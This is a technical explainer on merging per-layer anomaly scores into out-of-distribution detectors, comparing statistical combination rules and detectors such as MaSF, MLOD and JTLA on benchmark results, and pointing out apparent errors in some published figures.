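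The Cauchy rule converts each p-value into a number that follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The average of independent Cauchy numbers has the same distribution, so the 5% threshold is 6.3 for any number of layers. A tiny p-value produces a huge number that outweighs the rest, which is why dependence between layers has little effect on the far tail. A p-value near 1 produces a large negative number. For example, 0.999 gives about −318, which cancels a p-value of 0.001. An input that scores below every calibration input at some layer has a p-value of exactly 1 there, and the formula gives minus infinity, so no other layer can get that input flagged. Keeping calibration-based p-values slightly below 1 avoids the infinite value.

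The blurred picture, input A, has z-scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.2. If the layer scores are Gaussian and independent, its p-values are 0.00135, 0.115 and 0.421. Fisher's statistic is

$$-2\,(\ln 0.00135 + \ln 0.115 + \ln 0.421) \approx 19.3$$

This is well above 12.6 and corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.004. Simes' rule takes the smallest of $3 \times 0.00135$, $1.5 \times 0.115$ and $0.421$, which is also 0.004. Twice the mean p-value is 0.36. The next table adds input D, which is mildly unusual at every layer (1.8, 1.8 and 1.8), and input E, which is unusual only at the last layer (−0.8, −0.7 and 2.5).

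| | Fisher | Simes | Cauchy | Harmonic mean, uncorrected | Twice the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.36 |
| Input D | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Input E | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 1 |

Fisher's rule gives its smallest combined p-value for D and fails to flag E at the 5% level. Simes, Cauchy and the harmonic mean give nearly the same results as each other. When one p-value is far smaller than the rest, it determines all three.

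Magesh and colleagues compare two of these approaches on a pair of independent, standard normal scores. If an outlier shifts both scores up by 1, adding them detects it 41% of the time and Simes' rule 32%. If it shifts one score up by 1 and the other down by 1, the sum has the same distribution as for ordinary inputs, so adding the scores detects it only 5% of the time, while Simes' rule detects it 17%. They conclude that a plain sum is hard to justify when nobody knows what the outliers will look like, though they acknowledge that it works better in some cases.

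### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule is Simes' test

Several detectors use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which statisticians designed for testing many hypotheses at once. It limits the share of false discoveries among all the discoveries. Li and colleagues use it across layers, flagging an input if some $k$ satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{L}$$

Multiplying both sides by $L/k$ gives $\frac{L}{k}\,p_{(k)} \le \alpha$. Some $k$ satisfies this exactly when $\min_k \frac{L}{k}\,p_{(k)} \le \alpha$, which is Simes' test. The two names therefore refer to the same rule for a yes-or-no decision about one input.

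*Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) applies the procedure to p-values from several networks instead of several layers. In a comparison with an any-model rule, an average and a majority vote, the procedure kept the share of ordinary inputs it accepted close to the 95% target. The paper's proof assumes independent p-values, but the paper notes that certain forms of positive dependence are also allowed.

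The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can also be applied across inputs instead of layers when a detector screens many inputs. A 5% threshold applied to 10,000 ordinary inputs produces about 500 false alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that computes one p-value per input and then applies the procedure across inputs to control the share of false alarms among those it flags. A multi-layer detector could first merge each input's layer p-values and then apply the procedure to the merged values.

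### Layers are not independent

Each layer computes its activations from the output of earlier layers, so an ordinary picture that looks slightly odd at one layer tends to look odd at the next. Haroush and colleagues measured the correlation between layer statistics in a 34-layer ResNet and a DenseNet. In both networks, neighbouring layers correlated strongly, and more so towards the end. The correlation faded quickly with distance in the ResNet but persisted between distant layers in the DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The pattern seemed to depend more on the network than on the dataset. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that similarity between layers falls sharply with distance in contrastive models such as CLIP, which learn from matched images and captions.

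Correlation makes a sum vary more than independence predicts. If every pair of the three z-scores in the running example has a correlation of 0.5, their sum has a variance of 6 instead of 3. The threshold of 2.85, which was meant to give 5% false alarms, then gives 12%. With ten layers and the same correlation, a threshold set for independent layers gives 24%. Fisher's rule also gives too many false alarms, between 9% and 10% for the three correlated layers according to a standard approximation.

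Simes' rule is less affected by dependence between layers. When scores are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated, its false alarm rate stays at or below 5%. Magesh and colleagues note that the general theorem doesn't cover calibration-based layer p-values, since these depend on one another through the shared input. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence. It multiplies Simes' combined p-value by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1L$, which is 1.8 for three layers and 2.9 for ten.

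### Rules that hold under any dependence

Doubling the average of the layers' p-values gives a valid p-value under any dependence between them. No smaller factor is safe in general. For example, let $p_1$ be uniform, and set $p_2 = 0.05 - p_1$ when $p_1$ is at most 0.05 and $p_2 = p_1$ otherwise. Both p-values are uniform, yet their average equals 0.025 in 5% of cases. To guarantee at most 5% false alarms under any dependence, a detector can flag only averages up to 0.025.

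This protection makes the detector miss more outliers when the dependence between layers isn't the worst case. With three independent layers, an ordinary input has a doubled average of 0.05 or less only about 0.007% of the time, so the detector almost never raises a false alarm. It also rarely catches an outlier, because the three p-values must add up to no more than 0.075. A single layer with a p-value of 0.1 is enough to let an outlier through.

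Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) chose the doubled average for *p-DkNN* because they expected strong dependence between layers. Their detector finds the input's nearest neighbours in a validation set at each layer, then uses t-tests to check whether the input is significantly closer to one class than to another. The detector refuses to classify by default, so in this method a small p-value means that the input is accepted. This reverses the effect of averaging, so one layer that fails to support the predicted class can block acceptance, which suits a cautious system.

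Without adjustment, the detector was too cautious. On handwritten digits, where the network was about 99% accurate, a strict version could reject 10% of ordinary pictures. Dziedzic and colleagues made it less strict by giving more weight to deeper layers. With weights, the correction factor becomes the smaller of 2 and $1/\max(w)$, where $\max(w)$ is the largest weight. Putting 80% of the weight on one layer reduces the factor from 2 to 1.25.

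The p-DkNN paper compares detectors set to accept about 90% of ordinary inputs. On a network trained on pictures of clothing, p-DkNN accepted 16% of handwritten digits. Its predecessor DkNN, which counts disagreeing neighbours at each layer, accepted 44%, and a threshold on the network's own confidence accepted 75%. On a network for traffic signs, p-DkNN accepted 27% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the confidence threshold accepted 17%. These comparisons are between whole detectors, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging.

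*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these rules, with the usual direction, in a detector for language models. It takes scores at layers 7, 15 and 22 of two medical models, one for eye care and one for mental health. Each layer's score depends on how many of its most active neurons the detector must switch off before the model's answer changes in meaning. A question counts as more unusual when fewer are needed. The paper converts the scores to p-values and considers four merging rules: the doubled average, Bonferroni, the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean multiplied by $e$ (about 2.72).

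Fisher's statistic equals $-2L$ times the logarithm of the geometric mean, so the two contain the same information. The factor $e$ makes the geometric mean rule safe under any dependence, but it also raises the threshold. With three layers, the rule flags an input only if Fisher's statistic reaches 24.0, compared with 12.6 under independence, so it would not flag Input A, whose statistic is 19.3.

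For the harmonic mean, Gupta and colleagues use a factor of $\ln L$, which is 1.1 for three layers. That formula is right only in the limit of very many p-values. With three, the factor must be about 2.7 to cover every kind of dependence. A detector that uses 1.1 and a 5% threshold could have a false alarm rate as high as 12.5%.

Gupta and colleagues report AUROCs 2% to 37% higher than those of their baselines, which included single-layer and majority-vote versions. The gain over the best single layer was small, since layer 7 alone gave a curve comparable to the combined one. False alarms stayed below the chosen threshold at every setting for the eye-care model, but exceeded it at high thresholds for the mental-health model. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the calibration data, but if those runs used the harmonic mean, the small correction factor could be another cause.

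### Recalibrating the combined score

A developer can avoid both the independence assumption and the worst-case correction factors by treating the combined value as one more score and ranking it against calibration data. Haroush and colleagues build their detector this way:

1. Estimate the score distributions inside the network from one set of in-distribution data, and use them to compute p-values. The training data will do.
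2. Merge the layer p-values with any rule, such as Fisher's, for every input in a second in-distribution set that the network has never seen.
3. Merge the new input's p-values in the same way, and rank the result against those of the second set, using the formula with the added ones.

After step 1, the merged value is a fixed function of the input, so the ranking argument from the single-layer case still applies, whatever the dependence between layers. Using training data in step 1 introduces errors, but these affect the second set and the new input equally, so they don't bias the ranking. They can still make the detector less sensitive.

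*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) recalibrates p-values partway through combining them. It uses several encoders, which are separate networks that turn images into features, and keeps the smaller of two p-values for each. The smaller of two independent uniform numbers averages 1/3 instead of 1/2, so it is no longer a proper p-value. Ranking it against in-distribution validation data makes it approximately uniform again, and the detector then takes the smallest across encoders. A multi-layer detector could recalibrate the same way after merging the channels within each layer.

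Recalibration cannot recover the sensitivity lost to correlation. The correct threshold for the sum of the three correlated z-scores is 4.03 instead of 2.85. Input A, with a sum of 4.4, is still flagged, but input B, the picture of an unseen class, has a sum of 3.8 and is now missed. Haroush and colleagues saw this loss in practice and tried to reduce it by grouping weakly correlated layers and applying Fisher's rule within groups and Simes' rule across them, but the improvement was marginal.

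Another problem arises if the calibration data are sorted by true class while the new input is judged by its predicted class. An ordinary picture that the network misclassifies may look very unusual for the class it was assigned. Haroush and colleagues show that the false alarm rate could then be as high as

$$\alpha \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

For a 95% accurate network and a 5% threshold, this limit is 9.75%. One version of the test avoids the problem by computing a p-value for every class and flagging the input only if the largest p-value is below the threshold. Sorting the calibration data by predicted class would also solve it, because new and calibration inputs would then go through the same procedure.

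### MaSF: Simes within layers, Fisher across them

Haroush and colleagues call their detector MaSF, for Max-Simes-Fisher. For each channel, it takes the largest activation across positions and converts it to a p-value for the predicted class, treating both unusually high and unusually low values as anomalous. It combines the p-values within each layer using Simes' rule, then combines the results from every convolutional and fully connected layer using Fisher's rule. The paper's printed algorithm mistakenly takes a maximum in the Simes step, instead of the minimum given in the paper's own definition.

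They chose this design by testing eight combinations on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, with a DenseNet and a ResNet each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. The table gives average detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate for the versions that use the largest activation.

| Across layers | Across channels | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Simes | 96.4% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% |
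| Simes | Simes | 95.3% |
| Simes | Fisher | 90.1% |

Fisher's advantage across layers suggests that these outliers look odd at many layers. Within a layer, either few channels show the deviation or the channels are so correlated that adding them up helps little. Two thirds of the test pairings use shrunken TinyImageNet or LSUN pictures, whose resizing artefacts may make them look odd throughout the network, so the benchmark may favour Fisher's rule more than outliers in real use would. The winning version was also chosen using the same outliers that produced its headline score, but it led by only one point, so this can have inflated the score only slightly.

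Across the 18 pairings, MaSF averaged 96.4% and never fell below 83.7%. The Gram detector averaged 94.9%, and the Mahalanobis detector, with settings tuned on adversarial images, averaged 86.1%. The classifier's top probability reached 46.7%. A version of MaSF using only the best of three positions near the end of the network reached 64.7%, so much of MaSF's performance came from the additional layers. MaSF's calculations over all the convolutional layers of a small network took 11.6 milliseconds, compared with 394 for the Gram detector and 12.4 for the network itself.

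For these runs, Haroush and colleagues estimated every distribution from the network's training images, to keep the comparison with earlier work fair. They acknowledge that this voids the guarantee on false alarms. The detection rates don't depend on the guarantee, because the benchmark sets each detector's threshold on in-distribution test images.

They checked the guarantee separately with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. For each class, they used 800 held-out pictures to set the final distribution and another 200 to test it. The p-values of those 200 followed a uniform distribution, as the theory predicts. Detection averaged 98.1% over 12 pairings, the same as in the original runs on those pairings. They left out CIFAR-100 because it had too few held-out pictures, so the check does not cover the case in which calibration is hardest.

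To test the combination method with a different layer score, they converted each layer's Mahalanobis distance into a p-value and merged the layers with Fisher's rule. The average detection rate rose from 83.9% for the original Mahalanobis detector to 86.7%, without example outliers or the original's computationally intensive adjustment of each input. Some individual results changed much more, in both directions. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, detection of LSUN scenes rose from 38.4% to 90.1%, while detection of house numbers fell from 66.5% to 22.9%.

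MaSF was weak on near outliers. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 32.4% of CIFAR-100 pictures, against 33.7% for the top probability. With the datasets reversed, it caught 5.7%, against 17.6%. Haroush and colleagues expected early layers to add little but noise here, since near outliers share their basic features with the training data. They tried a weighted Fisher statistic that favours the final layer:

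$$F_w = -2\sum_\ell w_\ell \ln p_\ell, \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 1$$

Raising the final layer's weight from 5% to 25% increased average detection on the near-outlier pairings from 17.3% to 23.2%, still below the 27.6% achieved with the top probability. On the main benchmark, the same change reduced average detection from 96.7% to 94.2%.

### MLOD and its thresholds

Li and colleagues' method, MLOD, accepts any layer score, and they tested it with five merging rules: Benjamini–Hochberg, an adaptive variant of it, Benjamini–Yekutieli, Fisher and Cauchy. Their best-known result uses an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the distance to the 50th nearest training example as the layer score. The figures are averages over datasets of house numbers and textures, iSUN, and two versions of LSUN.

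| | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.09% | 95.78% | 67.84% | 83.37% |
| Fisher | 7.47% | 96.87% | 34.76% | 93.27% |
| Cauchy | 9.53% | 97.76% | 41.63% | 92.81% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.72% | 84.45% | 45.61% | 88.78% |

Fisher's rule cut the share of missed outliers by two thirds on CIFAR-10 and by half on CIFAR-100. Gains were much smaller with scores based on the network's output, which Li and colleagues tested on MSDNet, a network with classifiers at several depths. With the energy score, Fisher's rule lowered FPR95 only from 32.0% to 29.1% on average. It also missed more house numbers than the last layer alone (40.0% against 34.1%).

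Li and colleagues mention that layers may be highly correlated, but they use the chi-square threshold for Fisher's method, which assumes independence, and describe no recalibration. As written, their detector would probably raise false alarms on more than 5% of ordinary inputs. This would also affect the published FPR95 unless they reset the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary test inputs. They define the metric at "approximately 95%" acceptance but don't say how they achieved it.

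Some of the Benjamini–Hochberg figures suggest an error. For textures on CIFAR-10, the reported FPR95 is 20.7% and the AUROC is 65.3%. A detector that catches 79% of outliers at 5% false alarms must have an AUROC of at least 75%, so either the real false alarm rate was higher or the AUROC came from a different calculation. On MSDNet with the energy score, the AUROC is 67.2% for Benjamini–Yekutieli and 94.0% for Benjamini–Hochberg, even though the two rules differ only by a constant factor, which cannot change how inputs are ranked. Capping the corrected p-values at 1 would create ties and could explain part of the gap. The Fisher and Cauchy figures show no such contradiction, though Fisher's FPR95 is still in some doubt because its threshold assumes independence.

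### The floor under small p-values

With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can fall below 1/1001. Inputs beyond the most extreme calibration score therefore tie, as they do with ranks, and Fisher's rule can miss a highly abnormal input if only one layer gives it an extreme score. With 34 layers, an ordinary input has an average Fisher statistic of 68, and the threshold for independent layers is about 88. A layer with the minimum p-value contributes 13.8 instead of its usual 2, which raises the total to about 80, so even a very large deviation at that layer cannot push an otherwise average input over the threshold. Simes' rule has a similar limit, since with more than 50 layers a single minimum p-value gives a combined value above 0.05.

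Ties also affect recalibrated detectors. If a detector uses the smallest of 52 independent layer p-values, about 5.1% of ordinary inputs would reach the floor at some layer. No threshold separates these inputs from real outliers, so the detector would catch nothing at a 5% false alarm rate.

Haroush and colleagues had this problem with their weighted Fisher statistic. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the final layer has 100 channels, and there are only 500 calibration pictures per class. If the channels were independent, about a third of ordinary pictures would reach the floor in at least one of them. When the final layer received half of the total weight, the detection rate at 5% false alarms fell to 0% for all three outlier sets, although the AUROC was between 86% and 90%. When it received 10%, the detection rate was between 89.5% and 97.5%.

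The floor is a bigger obstacle when the detector also controls false alarms across many inputs. If Benjamini–Hochberg screens 10,000 inputs at a 5% level, and each p-value comes from 1,000 calibration inputs, it flags either no inputs or at least 200, because flagging fewer would require p-values below the floor. More calibration data would lower the floor. Fitting a smooth curve to the highest calibration scores would also separate inputs tied at the floor, but the p-values would then depend on the curve being right where there are almost no data to check it.

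## Modelling all the layer scores together, using ordinary data only

A joint model uses the dependence between layers as evidence, whereas rules that merge layer p-values treat it as something to correct for. The model treats an input's layer scores as one point, with one coordinate per layer, and tests whether that point lies where ordinary inputs lie. If two layers' scores nearly always agree on ordinary inputs, an input on which they disagree is suspicious, even when neither score is high.

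### Two layers that usually agree

Suppose two layers give normally distributed z-scores with a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary inputs, and a new input scores 1.5 at the first layer and −1.5 at the second. The scores sum to zero, the average for ordinary inputs, so the sum doesn't flag the input. The maximum doesn't either, since about 7% of ordinary inputs score above 1.5 at the first layer alone. But the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.45 on ordinary inputs, so this input's difference of 3.0 is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

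The Mahalanobis distance picks this up. It has the same form as the layer score of Lee and colleagues, but each point is now a list of layer scores $z(x)$ instead of a list of activations:

$$D^2(x) = (z(x)-m)^\top C^{-1} (z(x)-m)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the layer scores on calibration data. For two z-scores with correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25}{0.19} = 45$$

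Only 5% of ordinary inputs exceed 6.0, so the detector flags this one easily.

The joint distance does worse than the sum when an outlier raises the scores at both layers together. An input that scores 2 at both layers has a squared distance of 4.2 and is not flagged, because ordinary inputs that score high at one layer usually score high at the other. The sum flags it, because 4.0 is above the threshold of 3.2. When an outlier raises both scores equally, the joint distance flags it only once each score reaches 2.39, while the sum flags it at 1.60.

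The joint distance also treats unusually low scores the same as unusually high ones. An input that scores −2.5 at both layers looks more typical than almost any ordinary input, but the detector still flags it because its joint distance is 6.6.

The five invented inputs from the earlier examples show both effects. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the three layers, and thresholds each set for 5% false alarms.

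| | z-scores | Sum (threshold 4.03) | Squared joint distance (threshold 7.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A (blurred, known class) | 3.0, 1.2, 0.2 | 4.4, flagged | 11.3, flagged |
| Input B (unseen class) | 0.2, 0.8, 2.8 | 3.8, missed | 9.8, flagged |
| Input C (ordinary) | 0.5, −0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, passes | 1.5, passes |
| Input D (mildly unusual everywhere) | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 5.4, flagged | 4.9, missed |
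| Input E (unusual at the last layer) | −0.8, −0.7, 2.5 | 1.0, missed | 14.3, flagged |

Running both tests at 2.5% each keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. The thresholds rise to 4.80 and 9.35, and the pair catches all four anomalies (A, B, D and E). These inputs are invented, so the result is weak evidence of how well the pair would work in practice, but it does show each test catching anomalies that the other misses.

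Modelling the scores together takes a lot of calibration data, because a covariance matrix for 34 layers has 595 separate entries. If a developer estimates it from 100 calibration inputs, the average new ordinary input gets a squared distance of about 53, which is above the 5% threshold of 48.6 that would apply if the matrix were exact. With 1,000 inputs the average is about 35, close to the correct value of 34. Resetting the threshold on more ordinary data corrects the false alarm rate, but a badly estimated matrix still makes the distance noisy.

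### JTLA: neighbour counts and joint p-values

Layer scores may not be Gaussian, and a joint model doesn't have to assume they are. Raghuram and colleagues built a detector called JTLA on their four-step framework, with two ways of analysing layers jointly.

1. At each layer, find the input's $k$ nearest neighbours among labelled ordinary inputs that the network didn't train on, and count how many belong to each class.
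2. Compare these counts with the counts that are normal for the predicted class at that layer. The layer score is

$$T_\ell(x) = \sum_c k_c \ln \frac{k_c}{k\,\pi_c}$$

where $k_c$ is the number of neighbours from class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the share that class normally has. Classes with no neighbours contribute nothing.

3. Turn the scores into p-values, either for single layers and pairs of layers or for the whole list at once.
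4. Merge the p-values if there are several, and flag the input if the result is too small.

For example, suppose inputs that the network labels "cat" normally have 80% cats, 15% dogs and 5% trucks among their neighbours at some layer. An input with 8 cats and 2 dogs among its 10 neighbours scores 0.6, while one with 3 cats, 1 dog and 6 trucks scores 11.6. The network may still label the second input "cat", even though most of its neighbours at this layer are trucks.

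For a pair of layers, JTLA uses the share of ordinary inputs that score at least as high at *both* layers. This share is larger when high scores at the two layers occur together more often than chance, but it doesn't catch pairs that break the usual relationship between the layers. In the two-layer example, the pair (1.5, −1.5) gets a value of 0.067, the same as the first layer alone, because almost every ordinary input that reaches 1.5 at the first layer also exceeds −1.5 at the second. The pair values aren't true p-values. With two independent layers, 20% of ordinary inputs would get a value of 0.05 or less, rather than 5%. This doesn't affect the false alarm rate, because Raghuram and colleagues set the final threshold on ordinary data.

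The whole-list version can catch inputs whose scores break the usual pattern across layers. It measures the average distance from the input's list of scores to its $k/2$-th through $3k/2$-th nearest neighbours among the lists of ordinary inputs. The p-value is the share of ordinary inputs whose own average distance is at least as large. An input whose list falls in a region empty of ordinary lists gets a small p-value, however those lists are distributed.

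Raghuram and colleagues found that the whole-list version had slightly lower average precision than merging separate p-values with Fisher's method. Average precision is higher when the top-scoring inputs are mostly real attacks. They tested both methods on adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered slightly to fool the classifier. They used the PGD attack, which here changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that succeeds.

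| | House numbers, PGD | House numbers, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, single layers | 73.9% | 96.3% | 77.3% | 96.7% |
| Fisher, layers and pairs | 73.8% | 96.3% | 77.1% | 96.6% |
| Whole list of scores | 71.6% | 95.6% | 74.4% | 96.5% |

Adding the pairs changed almost nothing, which is less surprising given what a pair value measures. Raghuram and colleagues blame the sample size for the whole-list version's result. They estimated p-values separately for each class, from 500 to 5,000 inputs, and the method needs large samples to be accurate. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the sample size to check it. The attacks may also have raised the scores at many layers together, as with input D. A method that looks for unusual combinations would then be at a disadvantage even with unlimited data.

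In one setting, the whole-list version did outperform all the other methods that Raghuram and colleagues tested. They had designed an attack aimed at the Fisher version of their detector, and on handwritten digits that version weakened as the changes to the pictures grew.

Raghuram and colleagues also tested JTLA on outliers, using letters against a network for handwritten digits, and house numbers and CIFAR-100 classes against a network for CIFAR-10. JTLA beat two other detectors that use only ordinary data: DkNN, the neighbour-counting predecessor of p-DkNN, and Trust Score, which compares distances to the different classes. It did worse than the Mahalanobis detector, which learned from example outliers. They tried to make that comparison fair by testing on outlier classes that the Mahalanobis detector hadn't seen, though these came from the same collections as its examples. The outlier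 results appear only as plots. The comparison of Fisher with the whole list covers only adversarial inputs, so it is weak evidence about which version suits outliers.

### A table of scores for each text

When there are many classes, each input has a score for every combination of layer and class, and a joint model has to handle all of them. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) proposes a detector for text classifiers that combines each class's scores across the layers into one number, then takes the smallest of these numbers. For a model with 12 layers, an output layer and 150 classes, this reduces 1,950 scores to 150, and then to one. It takes the smallest because an ordinary text should look normal for at least one class, while an outlier should look odd for all of them.

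To reduce a column, the researchers fit a standard anomaly detector to the columns of the training texts from that class. One option is the *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate an input from the rest. Anomalies usually take fewer splits. The researchers also tried the local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Finally, they tried applying ordinary distance measures a second time, this time to the columns.

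The layer scores came from the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine similarity to the closest training text, and a *depth* score. Depth is calculated by projecting the input and a class's texts onto many random directions, finding the share of the texts on each side of the input in each direction, and averaging the smaller shares. It is close to one half for an input at the centre of the class and close to zero for a distant one. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between classes, so its table has only one column.

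The tests covered about 180 pairings of ordinary and outlier datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. The models were classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, language models that encode text but don't generate it. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Layer score | Last layer | Plain average over layers | Isolation forest | Best single layer, chosen with the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
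| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 74% | 94% | 95% |
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Depth | 66% | 84% | 89% | 90% |

The isolation forest came within three points of the best single layer each time without using any outliers. Averaged over the three layer scores, its AUROC was 92%, compared with 84% for the last layer. But almost all of that gain came from the depth score, which performs badly at the last layer. With the other two scores, the gain was two points, while results varied by 10 points or more from one pairing to the next.

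The plain average is also a weak baseline, because the researchers averaged raw scores without putting the layers on one scale. Its poor result with Mahalanobis distances therefore doesn't show that an isolation forest would beat a sum of z-scores.

Their headline result is much stronger. Computing cosine similarity at each layer and then applying depth to the column gave an average AUROC of 99%. This method wrongly flagged only 2% of ordinary texts when it caught 95% of outliers. It was the best of 15 combinations, all tested on the same outliers, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

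A more serious doubt is whether the reference columns vary at all. As the researchers define the score, each training text is compared with a training set that includes it. Its closest match is then itself, with a similarity of exactly 1 at every layer, so the reference columns are all identical. The researchers don't mention leaving each text out of its own comparison. If they didn't, an anomaly detector had no variation to learn from. Applying cosine similarity twice gave an AUROC of 100% on every French, German and Spanish pairing, even though the last layer averaged only 63% for models trained on French tweets. The code needs checking before anyone relies on these scores. The isolation forest with Mahalanobis distances doesn't have this problem in the same form.

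In an experiment with a vision transformer adapted to CIFAR images, the researchers reached the opposite conclusion, that combining layers gave no real advantage over using the last one. But an isolation forest on Mahalanobis distances had a higher AUROC than the last layer on nine of ten outlier sets, including 99.3% against 96.0% for house numbers. On the tenth set, CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 80.4%, against 96.0% for the last layer. CIFAR-10 was presumably the near-outlier set, so this matches the failures of the Gram detector and MaSF on near outliers.

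Modelling the whole table of layers and classes at once was usually worse. The average AUROC of the isolation forest fell from 92% to 83%. This would be expected from the data requirement, since the number of coordinates grows with the number of classes while the number of training texts stays the same.

### Scores across depth as a curve

An input's scores can be drawn as a curve from the first layer to the last. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) argues that outliers' curves differ in shape from those of ordinary inputs, and that earlier ways of combining scores don't use the layer order. Its method has four steps.

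1. At each layer, measure how far the input's activations extend in the direction of each class mean, and average over the classes using the network's own class probabilities $\sigma_c(x)$. Unlike the other layer scores, this one is larger for more typical inputs:

$$d_\ell(x) = \sum_c \sigma_c(x)\,\|f_\ell(x)\|\cos\angle\left(f_\ell(x), \mu_{\ell,c}\right)$$

2. Divide each layer's score by the largest value it takes on the training data.
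3. Average the rescaled training curves to get one typical curve, $\bar u$.
4. Multiply the input's rescaled curve by the typical curve, layer by layer, and add up the products. Flag the input if the total is too low.

The last step removes much of the appeal of using a curve. Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that their score is equivalent to a linear model over the layer scores, meaning a weighted sum whose weights come from ordinary data instead of example outliers. The order of the layers doesn't affect the score, since shuffling them the same way in both curves gives the same total.

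The shape of the curve also matters little. If the typical curve is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), an input with that exact curve and an input with the curve (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) both score 0.75. A joint distance would separate the two if ordinary curves are usually flat. The method therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as adding the layer scores. It should work well when outliers produce weaker activations at many layers, but it can miss an outlier with unusually strong activations, because longer activation vectors raise the score.

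Like the ranges in the Gram detector, the rescaling depends on the most extreme training pictures. If a single picture doubles a layer's maximum, the input's rescaled score and the typical value at that layer both halve, so the layer's contribution drops to a quarter of what it was.

However, the method needs few computing resources and little data. It stores class means but no covariance matrices, and Dadalto and colleagues found that 1% of the training curves was enough for very good results. They tested it with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, on five networks, including a vision transformer. The outliers were pictures of plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. They report better average detection rates and AUROCs than twelve other methods on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. These results could be due to the layer score as much as to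 the curve. Dadalto and colleagues present the method as a baseline, and the same curves could be used in a more sensitive comparison, such as the joint distance.

### What a developer still has to choose

None of these methods fits weights on example outliers, but each still has settings.

| | JTLA | Text score table | Score curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | Number of neighbours | Type of anomaly detector | Way of comparing curves |
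| How the researchers chose it | A formula based on sample size | Tests on the benchmark's outliers | Simplicity |
| Reference data | Held-out ordinary inputs | The classifier's training set | The classifier's training set |
| Layers | The input and the main blocks | All layers | All the chosen blocks and the output |

For JTLA, Raghuram and colleagues set $k$ to $n^{0.4}$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of ordinary inputs available to the detector. With 8,000 inputs this gives 37 neighbours. They report that the same formula served three rival methods about as well as searching over a range of values. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't test JTLA itself. They call $k$ the only hyperparameter, but they also had to choose how far to compress the activations before searching for neighbours. For a 34-layer ResNet, they reduced some layers from 65,536 numbers to 330 or 580. They chose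 the size that gave a nearest-neighbour classifier the fewest errors on the network's training data, so this choice needed no outliers either.

On that ResNet they used eight points: the input picture, the first convolution, four groups of blocks, the pooled features and the output. Using more layers generally helped. With PGD attacks on the house-number network, average precision was 73.8% with all layers and 63.5% with the output alone. With Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, the output alone did as well as all the layers together, which makes sense because that attack targets the output.

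If the reference scores come from the classifier's own training set, new ordinary inputs look too unusual, as they do with z-scores, and the effect is stronger at some layers than at others. A joint model fitted to these scores also learns distorted relationships between layers. Held-out data avoids both problems but leaves far fewer inputs for estimating the joint distribution.

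## Fitting layer weights by logistic regression

A developer who has example outliers can use them to set each layer's weight, usually with *logistic regression*, which finds the weighted sum of the layers' scores that best separates outliers from normal inputs. Lee and colleagues combined their Mahalanobis scores this way, and many later detectors reuse the step.

### The procedure

1. Take the output of each block of the network and average each channel over all its positions.
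2. From the training pictures, compute the class means and one shared covariance matrix for each block.
3. For a new picture, find the nearest class at each block. Then change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction brings the picture closer to that class, run the altered picture through the network, and measure the distance again:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x M_\ell(x)\right)$$

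4. Compute these block scores for a set of in-distribution pictures and a set of outliers, and fit a logistic regression that separates the two.
5. Use the regression's weighted sum of block scores as the detector's score.

The noise in step 3 moves every picture closer to some class, including the outliers, so it helps only if ordinary pictures move further than outliers do. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, give this intuition for a similar step in ODIN, the output-based detector. Adding the noise is slow because each block needs its own altered picture.

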